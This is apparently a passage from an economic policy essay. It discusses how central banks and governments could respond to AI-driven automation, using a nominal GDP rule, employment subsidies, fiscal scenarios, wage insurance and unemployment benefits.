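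Hetzel, a retired Federal Reserve economist, thinks a rule protects the Fed better than discretion does. Officials who decide meeting by meeting are in effect asking the public to trust them, and they have no agreed way to explain why they can't cut rates to make government debt cheaper. With a rule, a president who wants a rate cut has to argue publicly for a different path. The rule would have been awkward for the White House in 2026, when Ireland's formula gave a rate of about 6 percent.

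Both arguments are sound because they concern different moments. Politicians can do the most damage when the Fed chooses or changes the path, and the least while it follows one. The Fed could protect itself by adopting the formula for trend growth along with the rule, basing the formula on outside forecasts, and consulting Congress as Bernanke did.

### An employment subsidy

Even a well-chosen path would leave some people out of work when automation lowers the labour share. Fornaro and Wolf propose that the government tax capitalists and pay firms a small percentage of their wage bill. A firm that pays a worker $1,000 a week might get $25 back. Its costs fall, competition leads it to pass the saving on to customers, and wages buy more even without a raise. Workers spend the gain, while capitalists hardly cut their consumption, because in the model it depends mainly on their wealth.

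The subsidy works particularly well with the nominal GDP rule. In the first year of Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, holding spending flat at $100 left firms $1.50 short of the cost of employing everybody at the old wage. According to their formulas, a subsidy of 2.5 percent of the wage bill covers the gap. Everybody keeps a job and prices fall slightly, whereas full employment without the subsidy would have raised prices by 2.2 percent.

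Once the labour share reached 57 percent, the same policy would cost $3 of every $100 of output, or $900 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. A rising spending path lowers the cost because wages can catch up. In the earlier example, where the labour share falls to 57 percent in one year and employers keep giving 3 percent raises, the gap starts at about 2.7 percent of GDP and closes over nine or ten years, for a total of roughly 14 percent of one year's GDP.

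Fornaro and Wolf also simulate a constant subsidy in the version of their model where interest rates get stuck at zero. It lowers inflation early on and reduces the loss of output later. When everybody has a job, the subsidy reduces investment in machines, because workers' extra spending forces the central bank to raise its interest rate. In a depressed economy, it raises investment because firms expect better sales. The table gives the long-run results that their formulas imply for subsidies of different sizes, starting from an output of 100 and workers' consumption of 60.

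| Subsidy, percent of the wage bill | Output | Stock of machines | Jobs missing, percent | Workers' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 112 | 6 | 58.2 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 120 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 2.5 | 106 | 113 | 0 | 62.0 |
| 5 | 102 | 103 | 0 | 61.2 |

A subsidy of just under 1 percent is enough to get the economy away from the lower bound. A larger subsidy reduces output, and a permanent 5 percent subsidy uses up nearly all of the gain from automation, leaving workers worse off than a smaller one would. So the large subsidy that makes up for rigid wages should be temporary.

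The size of the gain in the second row is hard to believe, though the direction of the effects is more convincing. Each dollar of subsidy raises output by about $11, while economists usually estimate that a dollar of government spending raises it by between 50 cents and $2. The gain is so large in the model because workers spend everything, the tax barely affects capitalists' spending, and investment responds strongly to sales. Fornaro and Wolf also assume that the subsidy is too small to change any firm's decision to automate.

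A payroll tax cut would work the same way, and governments already have the systems to deliver it. American employers pay 7.65 percent of most wages in payroll tax, so a 2.5 percent subsidy equals a cut of about a third. Congress cut the employees' share by 2 points in 2011 and 2012. That raised take-home pay but not the incentive to hire, so a central bank worried about inflation would prefer a cut in the employers' share. Either cut would take money from Social Security, and Congress would have to replace it.

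### What central banks should leave to governments

Korinek, who is also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute, told the Bank of England that monetary policy would be "a blunt instrument" if labour market disruption caused a shortage of demand in particular sectors. He considers fiscal policy the best response because it would let the central bank concentrate on the whole economy. Redistribution is costly, so he and Joseph Stiglitz would also steer technology towards uses that raise the pay of the lowest earners. They expect steering to become less effective as labour becomes less important.

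Halperin similarly said in the Mercatus interview that a central bank can avoid making an AI transition worse but can't solve a problem that is really about redistribution. The economist's ideal is to tax the winners in a way that does little economic damage and give the money to those who would benefit most. He was surprised that so little research covered how to do this in practice.

The nominal GDP rule makes this division of labour stricter. If Congress sends out cheques while spending is already on its path, total spending starts to rise above it and the central bank has to raise interest rates. The cheques help the people who get them, but higher rates lead somebody else, perhaps a housebuilder, to spend less. Cheques raise total spending only when interest rates are stuck at zero and spending is too low, and then they help the central bank reach its target.

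Fiscal help also needs money, and growth from AI may provide less of it than it seems to. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the next 30 years without assigning them probabilities.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Fewer people working, percent | Who gets the extra income |
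|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody gains | 0.5 | 0 | Everybody, in proportion to income |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 | 0 | The top fifth |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 | 2 | The top fifth |
| Capital wins | 1.0 | 6 | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

Without extra growth from AI, federal debt is officially projected to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later. In the first scenario, GDP ends up 16 percent larger and debt is 39 points lower, at about 136 percent. But 30 of those 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Retirees' benefits rise with prices rather than wages, for example, and the money Congress votes each year for defence and other programmes falls from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of GDP. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen, because it has usually kept most such spending roughly stable as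 a share of GDP. The saving might therefore not be available to spend on displaced workers.

Another 7 points come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a faster-growing GDP even with higher interest rates. On a fixed 4 percent spending path, higher productivity would not raise nominal GDP, so most of those 7 points would disappear too. A heavily indebted government therefore has a financial reason to want a path that rises with growth. Halperin expects little relief on new borrowing under any policy, since interest rates would probably rise by at least as much as growth.

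The last two scenarios would strain the budget more than the first, because more people would need help. In the fourth, all the extra income goes to capital, while most federal revenue comes from taxes on pay.

### Wage insurance, benefits and cheques

Speed matters because automation could advance faster than Congress can act. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* (2026) notes that governments injected more than 6 percent of GDP during the pandemic and jobs and output recovered quickly. It says they are unlikely to do the same for a slow, diffuse threat, since inflation has turned officials and voters against such spending. A programme that already exists or starts automatically avoids that problem.

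| Policy | How soon help arrives | Which failure of the rule it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Employment subsidy | With the next payroll, once in law | Wages too rigid for a falling labour share |
| Expanding unemployment benefits | Within weeks of a layoff; extra weeks start months later | Lost income while people look for work |
| Wage insurance | Only after the worker finds a new job | Permanently lower pay after a layoff |
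| Cheques to households | Weeks after Congress acts | Too little spending when rates are at zero |

Unemployment benefits are the quickest of these to reach somebody laid off today, but the extra weeks of benefits may never start. In many American states they begin when unemployment reaches 6.5 percent. Adding the models' job losses to 4 percent unemployment would give a rate of about 5.2 percent in the Bank of Canada's example and 6.3 percent in Fornaro and Wolf's first year. The Senate Democrats' bill sets the threshold at 8.5 percent. Congress could instead tie the extra weeks to growth in total pay, which slows as soon as the labour share falls, though graduates who have never had a job would still get nothing.

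Wage insurance pays part of the difference when somebody takes a worse-paid job. An American scheme for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A man who went from $50,000 to $35,000 would have received $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second. By Davis and von Wachter's figures, he would lose about $70,000 over his lifetime even in good times, so the scheme replaced about a seventh of his loss. Wage insurance works well alongside steady spending because it encourages people to accept available work, but it doesn't help those who can't find any job.

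The government can send cheques quickly once legislators agree. Congress passed its first pandemic payments in late March 2020, and money reached bank accounts in mid-April. Cheques are the best remedy for a collapse in spending like the one in the Citrini story, because they don't depend on firms hiring. If Congress sends cheques to make up for a falling labour share while spending is on its path, it is redistributing income and should pay for them with taxes, because borrowing would push up interest rates.

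### Whether support delays job changes

The objection to this monetary and fiscal help is that it can keep people in jobs that ought to disappear. Brault and colleagues made the point about low interest rates, and it applies to subsidies too. If AI can handle a call centre's work, cheap credit and a wage subsidy may keep the staff there for another three years. They are then three years older when they have to look for new work, and other employers have gone without their labour.

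This objection applies less to the nominal GDP rule than to a policy of full employment regardless of the consequences, because the rule stops adding money once spending is back on its path. It applies more to the subsidy, which weakens the pressure on pay to adjust, although the subsidy goes to every employer and so does not tie people to their old jobs as a ban on layoffs would. That is another reason to publish an end date for the subsidy.

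Strong demand can also speed up job changes. People leave poor jobs when better ones are available, and in a slump they keep the jobs they have. Warsh attributed part of the low turnover of 2026 to the many workers who had already moved to jobs that suited them better after the pandemic, when employers were desperate for staff. Inflation was high in those years, so the episode doesn't justify overshooting, but it suggests that generous spending doesn't have to keep people from changing jobs.

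Some delay is also worthwhile. Dynan and colleagues point out that if demand for a skill falls gradually, some people retire and newcomers choose other fields, so fewer lose their jobs. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of an occupation retires each year, so it can shrink at that rate without layoffs as long as nobody new joins. An occupation that shrinks by 10 percent a year has to push out three people for every one who retires. Slowing such a rapid decline helps people in their fifties, who have the least time to recover from a layoff. For a 25-year-old in the same occupation, wage insurance and a strong job market elsewhere help more than a few extra years in a job that will disappear.
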